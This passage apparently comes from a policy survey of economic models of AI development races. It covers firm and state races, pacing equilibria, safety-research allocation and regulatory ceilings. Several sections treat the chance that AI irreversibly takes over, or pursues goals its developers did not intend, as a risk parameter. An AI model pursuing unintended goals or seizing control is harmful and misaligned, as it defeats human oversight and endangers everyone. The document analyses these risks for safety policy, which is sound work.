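Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Suppose the winner gets $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm $200 billion, whoever causes it. With a few careful firms, the risk of catastrophe might be 10%. The winner then expects to gain $70 billion and each loser expects to lose $20 billion. With many firms cutting corners on safety, the risk might be 40%, so even the winner expects to lose $20 billion,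 and each of the others $80 billion.

Every firm would now be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue only gives up its chance of winning, and winning is still worth $60 billion more than losing. As in Tan's race, the cost of the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison. Dziuda says such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). The firms would also have a reason to ask for a rule that binds them all, even as they keep racing.

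### Resources, mergers and promises

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous if there are more. Timing is a plausible explanation. Firms that expect to gain from AGI spend on speed partly to get the gain early. If extra resources already bring AGI closer, these firms have less need to hurry and can put a larger share into safety. Firms that expect to lose have a reason to go slowly, because delay postpones the loss. But when every firm has more resources, one firm's restraint delays AGI less, and the pressure to beat rivals matters more.

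A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry of two or three firms more dangerous, and a subsidy could make a crowded industry more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A regulator would find this difficult because the critical number depends on the size of the prize, the cost of a catastrophe and how much spending on safety reduces the risk, and nobody has good estimates of any of them. Mergers also raise prices and concentrate power, so a lower risk in the model isn't enough to justify them.

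A firm can sometimes help itself by promising to go slowly. According to the Harris School's account, its rivals slow down too if they believe the promise. One reason may be that each rival becomes more likely to win, so it cares more about its own precautions.

Such a promise would fail in the two-team race described earlier. If the leader committed to complete safety, the follower would win with a safety level just under 0.7. The risk of disaster would fall from 70% to about 30%, but at enmity 1 the leader would get nothing. Voluntary restraint is more plausible when a slower firm still has a fair chance of winning.

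Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a role for a cautious public entrant, a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. It might win with a safer system, and it can encourage private firms to be more careful. But it also adds a competitor to the race, and the benefit could disappear if a later government ordered the project to catch up.

### One winner, costly safety and a single choice

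*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that the race becomes more dangerous as safety depends more on the loser's precautions. Safety is then partly a public good, so each state is tempted to rely on the other's efforts. The state that falls behind is also likely to have skimped more on safety.

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot stay out of the race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, considers two sides that can each build or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. But if one side holds back, the other faces the same choice as a single firm that would also lose its gain in a catastrophe. Its break-even risk is W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning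 and D is the loss from a catastrophe. If D is nine times W, the break-even risk is 10%. At higher risks, neither side would break a mutual pause. The harm from losing the race does not affect the break-even risk, because a rival that has stopped cannot win.

For the firms with a $100 billion prize and a $200 billion loss, the limit is a risk of one-third. At a 40% risk, each would stay out if it were sure that the others would, so they need a way to check on one another. At 25%, they would also need a common rule with penalties. Five firms racing at that risk would each expect to lose $35 billion, but one that built alone would expect to gain $25 billion, so each would be tempted to break the pause.

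When competitors can stay out of the race, however, the forum post argues that danger from the losers' systems strengthens the case for holding back, because a side that joins adds a second system that might cause a catastrophe. If the risk is high enough, both sides holding back can become the only equilibrium.

Both *Racing to the Precipice* and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also assume that taking precautions slows developers down. The risk of disaster depends heavily on how much. If complete safety lowered a developer's capability by only a tenth of the greatest possible level instead of half, two bitter rivals who knew each other's capability would run a 10% risk of disaster instead of 42%. Some precautions may even help a firm compete, since a bank will not buy a model that leaks its customers' records. Rivalry encourages that kind of safety work but discourages precautions that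 mainly protect people who are not customers.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that firms in both models decide only once. A firm cannot slow down for a month, see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. Real AI companies can do this, at least when they can observe one another's progress, so one-move models may underestimate how much restraint rivals can sustain.

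## Races that unfold over time: when rivals hold back without being forced

Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking firms that respond to each other as the race unfolds, and ask when these responses are enough to keep both at a safe pace without a regulator.

### A safety threshold that moves

In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) at every moment, and a year at full speed adds one unit to its capability. Improvements in safety research and public institutions raise the safety threshold, the highest capability the world can handle without danger, by g units a year. Because g is less than 1, a firm at full speed eventually passes the threshold.

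No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face the same hazard rate, and a disaster would permanently end the profits of both. The less capable firm's systems do not add to the risk.

Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them by a smaller amount, β. If both firms race, their profits each grow by a = α − β per year. If both pace, advancing only as fast as the threshold, profits grow by only g × a per year, but the danger never arises.

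Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold, above which the hazard rate is a constant h. If r is the discount rate, racing forever is worth 1/(r − a + h) times a firm's current yearly profit, and pacing forever is worth 1/(r − ga) times that profit. The hazard rate acts like an addition to the discount rate because a firm collects each year's profit only if no disaster has happened yet.

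With r = 0.15, a = 0.10 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 years of current profit. Racing is worth 14.3 years of profit if the hazard rate h is 2% and 7.7 years if h is 8%. Pacing and racing are worth the same when h = (1 − g)a, which is 5% here.

When the annual hazard rate is below 5%, both firms prefer to race, even though a rate of 2% gives an 18% chance of disaster within ten years. This comparison counts only the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

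### From a shared preference to an equilibrium

So far, the comparison shows only what the firms would choose if they decided together. Pacing must also be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by breaking away alone.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm develops at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, two equally advanced firms race up to the threshold and then keep pace with it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader may keep racing for a time before it waits.

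With a constant hazard rate, there are two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

If α is 0.14 and β is 0.04, the cutoffs are hazard rates of 5% and 7%.

The lower cutoff matches the joint comparison because a firm can always secure at least the value of a joint race by racing. Racing alone carries the same danger as a joint race, and the rival can at most keep up. So either firm would break away when a joint race is worth more than pacing.

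The upper cutoff comes from the case where the leader's rival will race regardless. By slowing to the speed of the threshold, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of yearly profit growth and avoids the hazard h, so it slows down only if h is above (1 − g)α. When both firms slow down, each loses less because its rival's progress does less damage to its profits. Between the cutoffs, a firm wants to slow down only if its rival will do the same.

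Two heads of AI companies have described their own position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do.

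Between the cutoffs, a threat can keep both firms pacing. Both pace as long as neither has raced, and if one does, both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. But it works only if the firms already expect each other to pace, since both will race if each expects the other to.

Even above the upper cutoff, where the model predicts only pacing, two level firms could still race if both expect a race. A firm that slows down reduces the danger only if it is ahead. If the firms are level and one will race regardless, the other gains no safety by slowing down, since the racing firm's systems are the dangerous ones. Fudenberg and Koh reject the racing strategy at high hazard rates because it would be a mistake for a firm that had a lead.

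Restraint also has to begin early. At a hazard rate of 8%, two evenly matched firms above the threshold will pause if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because the lost growth and continued danger during the pause would outweigh its benefits.

Even successful cooperation may be unsafe. If α is greater than r + h and the hazard rate is between the two cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but taking turns exposes everyone else to a danger that pacing would avoid.

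### Faster safety work, higher risk and patience

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because a firm that paces gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 5% to 2% and from 7% to 2.8%. At a hazard rate of 3%, of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when g is 0.5, and only pacing is when g is 0.8.

Safety progress has a weaker effect if the hazard rate rises with the distance above the threshold. Racing firms then stay closer to the threshold and face less danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

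A higher hazard rate favours pacing, so a safeguard that lowers the rate can make disaster more likely. For example, if a new safeguard cuts the hazard rate above the threshold from 8% to 3% but leaves the threshold where it is, firms that could have paced without danger race instead, with a 26% chance of disaster within ten years. A safeguard that raised the threshold would not have this effect, because the firms could advance further without danger.

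The discount rate does not affect the cutoffs when the hazard rate is constant, because it lowers the values of racing and pacing in the same way. If the hazard rate rises as firms move further above the threshold, patient firms are more inclined to hold back, because they give more weight to the greater danger later in the race.

### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

Companies develop AI systems internally for months before releasing them. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. If the delay is one year and g is 0.5, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of half a unit before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap because both firms are moving at full speed.

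Pacing is never an equilibrium below the lower cutoff, however short the delay, and is always one at or above the upper cutoff, however long the delay. Between the cutoffs, it is an equilibrium only if the delay is short enough. In the example, the longest delay that allows pacing is about 6.6 years at a hazard rate of 6%, but only six months at 5.1%, where firms barely prefer pacing to racing. This limit also depends on how much a lead is worth. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, net profit growth is the same as before, but the limit at a 6% hazard rate falls to one year.

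Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. The reports would have to reach competitors, or someone competitors trust. Better information makes restraint possible, but all of them racing remains an equilibrium no matter how long or short the delay is.

This version also assumes that a model brings neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. That leaves out the dangers before release that METR emphasises, so outside evaluators may be valuable even if they don't change how competitors behave.

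*Racing to Ruin* examines slow information in a different race, where a firm that stops cannot start again. The danger comes from developing more capable systems, so it ends once both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard rate rises above α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

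When news is slow, the first firm to stop loses ground while its rival keeps developing, and the danger continues. If the news is too slow, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and a disaster eventually happens. When the hazard rate is constant and above α, one firm can gain by stopping first only if the average delay is shorter than

(h − α + β) / (r × α)

With r = 0.15, α = 0.14, β = 0.04 and a hazard rate of 16%, the limit on the delay is about 2.9 years. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, where the hazard rate is 1, the limit is 15 years if their rates are yearly. That hazard rate means a 63% chance of disaster within a year, so with a 15-year delay the rival has only about a 6% chance of hearing the news before disaster strikes. Stopping is still worthwhile because a firm that keeps racing will probably have little time left to enjoy its profits.

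When firms do not trust each other, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make cooperation harder. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be one that will never stop. They can still agree to stop on the same date, but each will be tempted to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for that proof is dangerous, which helps keep the agreement together. Faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so the agreement can collapse. If news becomes faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will quickly follow.

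In the same example, if each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop, an agreed date works when the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years, and stopping first works when it is shorter than about seven months. In between, both firms race until disaster. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm by shortening the delay into this range, although the exact range depends on an extreme hazard rate and very low trust.

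### A race in which the size of the disaster does not matter

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion about a race already under way between two firms or states to deploy AGI. The winner takes most of a prize V, and the loser gets a share s, which Tan expects to be close to zero. Deployment costs the leader an amount I and causes a catastrophe with probability p, in which case each player loses L, whichever of them deployed.

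The leader expects to receive

(1 − s)(1 − p)V − pL − I

and the follower expects to receive

s(1 − p)V − pL

A player prefers to lead if the first amount is larger than the second. Subtracting the second from the first removes pL, which leaves

(1 − 2s)(1 − p)V − I

The player therefore deploys if V is greater than I / [(1 − 2s)(1 − p)], and the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision.

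In one example, two players compete for a prize of $100 billion, and the loser gets no share. Deployment costs $6 billion and carries a 40% risk of a catastrophe in which each player would lose $200 billion. The leader expects to lose $26 billion and the follower $80 billion, so each prefers to lead. They would prefer to lead for any prize above $10 billion, but the leader expects a net gain only if the prize exceeds $143 billion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe were ten times as large, the upper figure would rise to about $1.3 trillion and the lower one would stay at $10 billion.

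Players may be less willing to hold back if they think their rivals' systems are riskier than their own. If a player thinks its own system carries a 30% risk and its rival's a 40% risk, deploying first appears to prevent $20 billion of expected loss. It would then deploy however small the prize, and a larger possible catastrophe would give it more reason to hurry. Tan calls this perceived gain the "saviour premium" and cites several heads of AI companies who have justified their own speed this way. Both players can believe that their own system is safer, though at least one of them must be wrong.

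### Why the models disagree

The main disagreement is over what happens when a player holds back. In Tan's model, a follower that holds back still faces the full risk pL, because its rival deploys an equally dangerous system at that moment. The risk is the same whether or not the follower deploys, so it doesn't affect the follower's choice.

Now suppose that if a player holds back, its rival will deploy with probability q, and otherwise nobody will. Restraint then prevents part of the expected loss, as in the break-even rule with a rival. With the figures above, deploying is better only if q is above about 33%, or above about 93% if the possible loss is ten times as large. A larger possible loss therefore does deter a player, unless its rival is almost certain to deploy.

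Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence supports this reading. If neither side in a nuclear standoff attacks, both survive, so the harm a war would do counts against striking first. Tan also accepts that mutual restraint can be stable before an AI race begins, if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. The cancellation result applies once a player takes its rival's deployment as given.

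In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the danger disappears if both firms hold back, and a leader can remove it for a time by slowing down alone. A firm that is behind, like Tan's follower, cannot do this. Whether a company can reduce the danger by holding back therefore depends partly on whether it is in the lead.

The models also differ on whether a rival can respond. In the pacing model, a firm that breaks away earns more for a time, but its rival can then start racing too. The prospect of a long and dangerous race makes breaking away less attractive. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the game, so the loser cannot respond. Tan compares the payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to future research. Safety improves with time in the model, but the comparison omits the extra safety that both players would gain by waiting.

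Monitoring plays a different role in Tan's account because the race has a finish line, which Fudenberg and Koh's firms never face. Tan expects reliable verification to calm the early part of a race, because a leader that knows its rival is far from AGI can take its time. Near the end, a lagging player may learn from the same information that it is about to lose everything, and it may rush out an unsafe system.

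Tan therefore proposes remedies that change the payoffs. One is to give the loser part of the prize. In the example, that share would have to be about 48% for the players to wait as long as a planner who counted both players' losses would. Another is to make the leader post a deposit that it would lose if it deployed without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice one player's loss, or $400 billion in the example. Tan concedes that nobody could post enough to cover a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments.

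The pacing model's assumptions seem to fit today's commercial competition better than Tan's do. Several companies sell competing AI systems at the same time, and one that falls behind can still earn money and catch up. Tan's assumptions would fit better if a single system could give its owner lasting control over everyone else. People who agree about the danger may therefore disagree about whether restraint can work, because they disagree about whether such a system is close.

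The pacing model makes other optimistic assumptions, including that there are only two firms and that both know exactly where the safety threshold is. In practice, a company that wants to keep going can argue that its systems are still safe, and its rivals may find it hard to tell whether it has stopped holding back. Firms may also respond only partially to each other, as in Gan's calibrated race, where one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

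The two models make different predictions about a warning shot, a serious but survivable AI accident that convinces companies the danger is greater than they thought. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a warning shot could move firms from racing to pacing if their new estimate of the hazard rate is above the lower cutoff and they can see each other slow down. In Tan's example, if the players raise their estimate of the risk from 40% to 70%, the prize needed to trigger deployment rises only from $10 billion to $20 billion. Tan expects an accident to be decisive only if it leads governments to impose liability or make the winner share the prize.

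## A calibrated race between three AI labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates how much faster three frontier labs would develop AI in competition than under a common rule. Neither Fudenberg and Koh's model nor Tan's shows this. Gan's model is calibrated, meaning that Gan chose its numbers so that it reproduces a particular scenario.

Most of the scenario comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It concerns the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers these figures "for the sake of example".

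### Computing power, safety knowledge and two sources of danger

Each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45%, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does.

Capability research has diminishing returns, so a lab needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast. Better models also speed up the research, which runs ten times as fast on the same computing power by the end of the takeoff period. As a result, labs at full speed take about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three months to cover the second.

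Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Gan separates two sources of danger. The danger of having a capable system lasts as long as the system exists, while the danger of advancing to a stronger one depends only on how much capability the lab gains. Gan assumes that each source accounts for half of the danger at full speed, and that three-quarters of the total comes in the last three months.

Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both dangers in every later system. At the usual 5% share, a year of research cuts all later danger by 64%. Slowing down gives this knowledge more time to accumulate before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also means living with each system for longer. With Gan's figures, the benefit of slowing down outweighs the harm. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and the labs would not slow down even under a common rule.

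### What makes a racing lab accept a month's delay

Each lab chooses a fixed research share, the share of its computing power that goes to capability research. The labs compete for commercial leadership, which is worth half of the industry's value at the end of the period. They split the other half equally, whoever wins. If any lab causes a catastrophe, all three get nothing.

Arriving earlier makes a lab more likely to win but does not guarantee a win. Gan sets the strength of the contest, k, at 0.075 a month. A lab that arrives one year before two tied rivals then wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

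Suppose one of three evenly matched labs considers finishing the race a month later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the delay reduces its expected payoff by 0.25%. Its chance of winning also falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which lowers the expected value of the prize by 5%. Because the prize makes up half of the lab's expected payoff, this reduces the payoff by another 2.5%. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at least 2.75% relative to its current level.

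A lab that slows down alone makes only its own system safer, and that system accounts for a third of the danger. It will accept the delay only if the same delay by all three labs would bring three times the required benefit. If N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate and p the prize's share of the industry's value, the required reduction is

N × [r + k(N − 1)p / N] = Nr + k(N − 1)p

Gan measures this reduction in cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard rates over the whole takeoff period. With three labs, the reduction is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% for each month of delay. Discounting accounts for 0.25%, the risk externality for 0.50% and the contest for 7.5%.

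A common rule delays every lab equally, so one of them still wins the prize. All of the danger is also counted under the rule, so the only remaining loss is the 0.25% from discounting. Together, the labs would accept a month's delay for one thirty-third of the benefit that a racing lab requires.

### Racing, a common rule and one cautious lab

The difference in required benefit leads to very different speeds.

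| | Research share | Length of takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule almost stops capability research. The labs still finish within six years because their computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in that time, so even 0.06% of it eventually exceeds everything they had at the start. It is doubtful whether companies would keep buying computers on that scale for such slow research. The rule also maximises the labs' joint profits rather than society's welfare, so it ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and what customers would lose by waiting for better AI.

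The version with a 12-month limit is closer to what one country could do. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted development. If a common rule for American labs used up this lead, it would achieve about 40% of the unlimited rule's reduction in risk. A longer delay would probably need an agreement between countries, which Gan studies in a separate model.

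Suppose that one lab adopts the 0.06% research share and the others are free to choose. Its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. If its rivals carried on as before, the risk would fall only to about 61%, because their systems account for two-thirds of the danger. But they slow down somewhat, cutting their research share from 50% to 35%, because each now expects to win about half the time and a further head start would add proportionally less to its expected payoff. The risk therefore falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule achieves.

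If the prize were worth less than three times what each lab receives regardless, a small slowdown by one lab would lead its rivals to speed up. A voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not last, because each lab would gain by breaking it. But the labs in this model choose their speed only once, so they cannot punish a rival for racing, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can.

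### More safety work without a limit on speed

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that lets each company choose its own speed. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because every lab gains as much as before from arriving early. But audits could lower the risk if they led to more or better safety research.

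Gan tests this by raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%. If the labs kept their research share at 50%, the risk would fall to about 46% under the model's formulas. But safer systems make speed less dangerous, so the labs raise their research share to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4.1%. Racing labs also speed up if safety research becomes more productive, and the extra speed cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

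This probably exaggerates how much real labs would speed up. With 25% of computing power in safety research and 75% in capability research, none is left for customers. The labs in the model can do this because customers bring them no income during the race, but a real company that stopped serving customers would soon have trouble paying for its computers. Gan has to fix the safety share for the same reason, because labs that could choose it would move computing power from customers to safety research even without an audit.

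More safety work can lower the risk substantially if something prevents the labs from speeding up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) keeps the research share at 50% and takes the computing power for extra safety work from customers. Raising the safety share to about 15% throughout lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. Starting with more than a third of computing power in safety research and reducing it later lowers the risk to 51%, with the same loss to customers. Early safety research protects more of the later systems, and customers lose less because the models they give up are still relatively weak.

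### Publishing every discovery

Labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they published every capability finding immediately. All three would then work from the same knowledge and reach each level together, so none could win the prize by hurrying.

Publishing research would also remove the risk externality. When research is secret, a lab that hurries gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but speeds up only a third of the danger. If the labs share their research, hurrying brings forward all three arrivals and all of the danger, so each lab weighs the same gains and losses as the three would together.

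Real releases fall short of this ideal. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and a lab that keeps some of its research private has a reason to race again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read published findings, and criminals, who might use them. It omits criminals because the danger it describes comes from AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

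A proposal from the AI Futures Project uses part of the same reasoning. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, to safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. Regulators would not have to decide whether each project was about safety, because a company that used this computing power to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. Companies would still race on the rest of their research, since it would remain private.

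### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan assumes that racing leads to a 75% risk and that labs devote half of their computing power to capability research, so the calculation is not independent evidence for the first figure or a prediction of the second. Under the second assumption, Gan calculates that a month's delay would reduce cumulative hazard by 8.3%, and attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the risk externality cannot explain. The 7.5% is this remainder, which Gan calculates without market data.

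These effects are smaller when the starting risk is lower. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% risk at full speed, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A month's delay is then worth only 1.7%, which leaves about 1% for the contest. A one-year lead would multiply a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.1, compared with 2.5 in the main scenario. The common rule still lowers the risk, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

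Below a starting risk of about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed speed, because delay prevents so little danger that labs would put more than half of their computing power into capability research even with no prize to win. In surveys, AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, but those estimates are for AI development in general, and a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous. Still, fast development could result from a belief that the danger is small as well as from competition, and the model provides no way to distinguish between them.

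The share of the danger attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own system, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The two causes reinforce each other because a lab that counts a third of the danger needs three times the benefit to give up any given private gain. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the main scenario and 44% when the starting risk is 25%.

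The fit also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. With the same 75% risk packed into less time, each month with a dangerous system adds more risk, so getting through the period quickly has a safety benefit of its own. No strength of contest then makes a 50% research share an equilibrium. This is a serious limitation because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months. If Gan instead keeps the contest at its original strength, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months race even harder, with a research share of 95%.

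The assumed division of computing power is easier to defend. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, which imply that at least 62% of its computing spending in 2025 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. Those uses include research and serving free users. An outside estimate puts research at about half of OpenAI's computing spending in 2025. In one week of 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing. The exact research share makes little difference to the risk. If racing labs devote 25% of their computing power to research instead of 50%, the risk is 66%, and if they devote 75%, it is 79%.

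### Promising both a limit on risk and a limit on delay

A common rule can do more if it also governs how labs use the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same assumptions about danger to a single regulated path of development. Together with the race results, this gives the following risks of catastrophe.

| | 5% of computing power for safety | 25% for safety |
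|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule with 12 months' delay | 47% | 16% |

Most of the paper concerns a regulator who wants to promise that the monthly hazard rate will stay below a ceiling and that no capability advance will be delayed by more than a year. The ceiling is about 1.6% for each of three companies, or 4.9% combined. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

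Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety. The total is about 17 months, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

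The labs also need computing power to develop the final system, so meeting that minimum may not be enough. Gan describes a policy that works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. All computing power goes to safety research for the first year, and the labs then follow the original 18-month path. Their computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest stays in safety research. At 69%, the total risk is 8%. Between 57% and 69%, Gan cannot say whether any policy would work.

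Under this plan, customers would get nothing for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. That loss looks small because AI is much more useful at the end of the five years. The plan also assumes that labs could keep doubling their computing power every six months without income from customers, which would require very patient investors or government funding. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a milder plan with 7.5 months of pure safety research would be enough. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the plan would also leave an 8% risk.

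A regulator can instead fix how labs divide their computing power, which makes the dates of new systems predictable but leaves the risk uncertain. A ceiling limits the hazard rate, but the length of the resulting delay is uncertain. If safety research turned out to be half as productive as expected, Gan's version of the ceiling would delay development by 25 months, more than twice the delay that the deadline allows.

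Slowing down can raise the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting the research share to 7.7% would add 5.4 percentage points, because the labs would spend longer with dangerous systems. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the early systems are not very dangerous and the computing power added during the pause would let the labs pass through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the risk. Critics of a pause also fear that labs would rush when it ended, making each advance more dangerous, and the benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that rushing does not have this effect.

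## Models of races between states

A regulator can fine a company that breaks a common rule, and the people it harms can sue. No court or regulator has that power over the United States or China, so a limit on both lasts only if each prefers keeping it to breaking it. States also compete for security, because the loser may have to live with a rival's military superiority. Their secrets leak too, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two.

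When one state arms to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and arms too, a problem known as the security dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could create this problem before anyone has built it, because the mere possibility of a sudden leap in capability gives each side a reason to hurry.

### When a truce can hold

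In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated path to AGI. The first country to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. A country that stays careful while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss of c when AGI arrives.

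If both are careful, a country that breaks the truce raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 1 − x. It gains from doing so if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If coming first is worth $10 trillion more than coming second and x is 30%, accelerating alone is worth $2 trillion. If c is smaller than that, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, neither would break a truce, but both accelerating is still an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates suffers the loss whether or not it accelerates too. Each therefore needs a way to verify what the other is doing.

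A truce can hold at a lower c if careful development earns more than accelerating before AGI arrives. Suppose c is only $1 trillion, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and each country keeps to one pace until AGI arrives. Neither country breaks the truce if careful development earns it at least $111 billion more per round than accelerating alone would.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. On that assumption, a race also risks war between great powers and loss of control over the technology, so a state that puts survival first should prefer a truce.

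### When the state that is behind takes more risk

As in the one-move races, a state that believes it is weak takes more risk when capabilities are secret, and one that is close behind takes more risk when they are public. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example of each. In 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the United States, knowing it was close behind, hurried to catch up. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and the missile case shows that the United States built faster, but not that it took less care.

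The danger also depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take, and it began spending heavily to speed it up. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a race becomes more dangerous as it becomes clearer how to reach the goal.

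*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds the option of waiting. Two states gain knowledge over time, and in each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, its enmity towards the winner, and a disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1. Enmity is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than cause a disaster.

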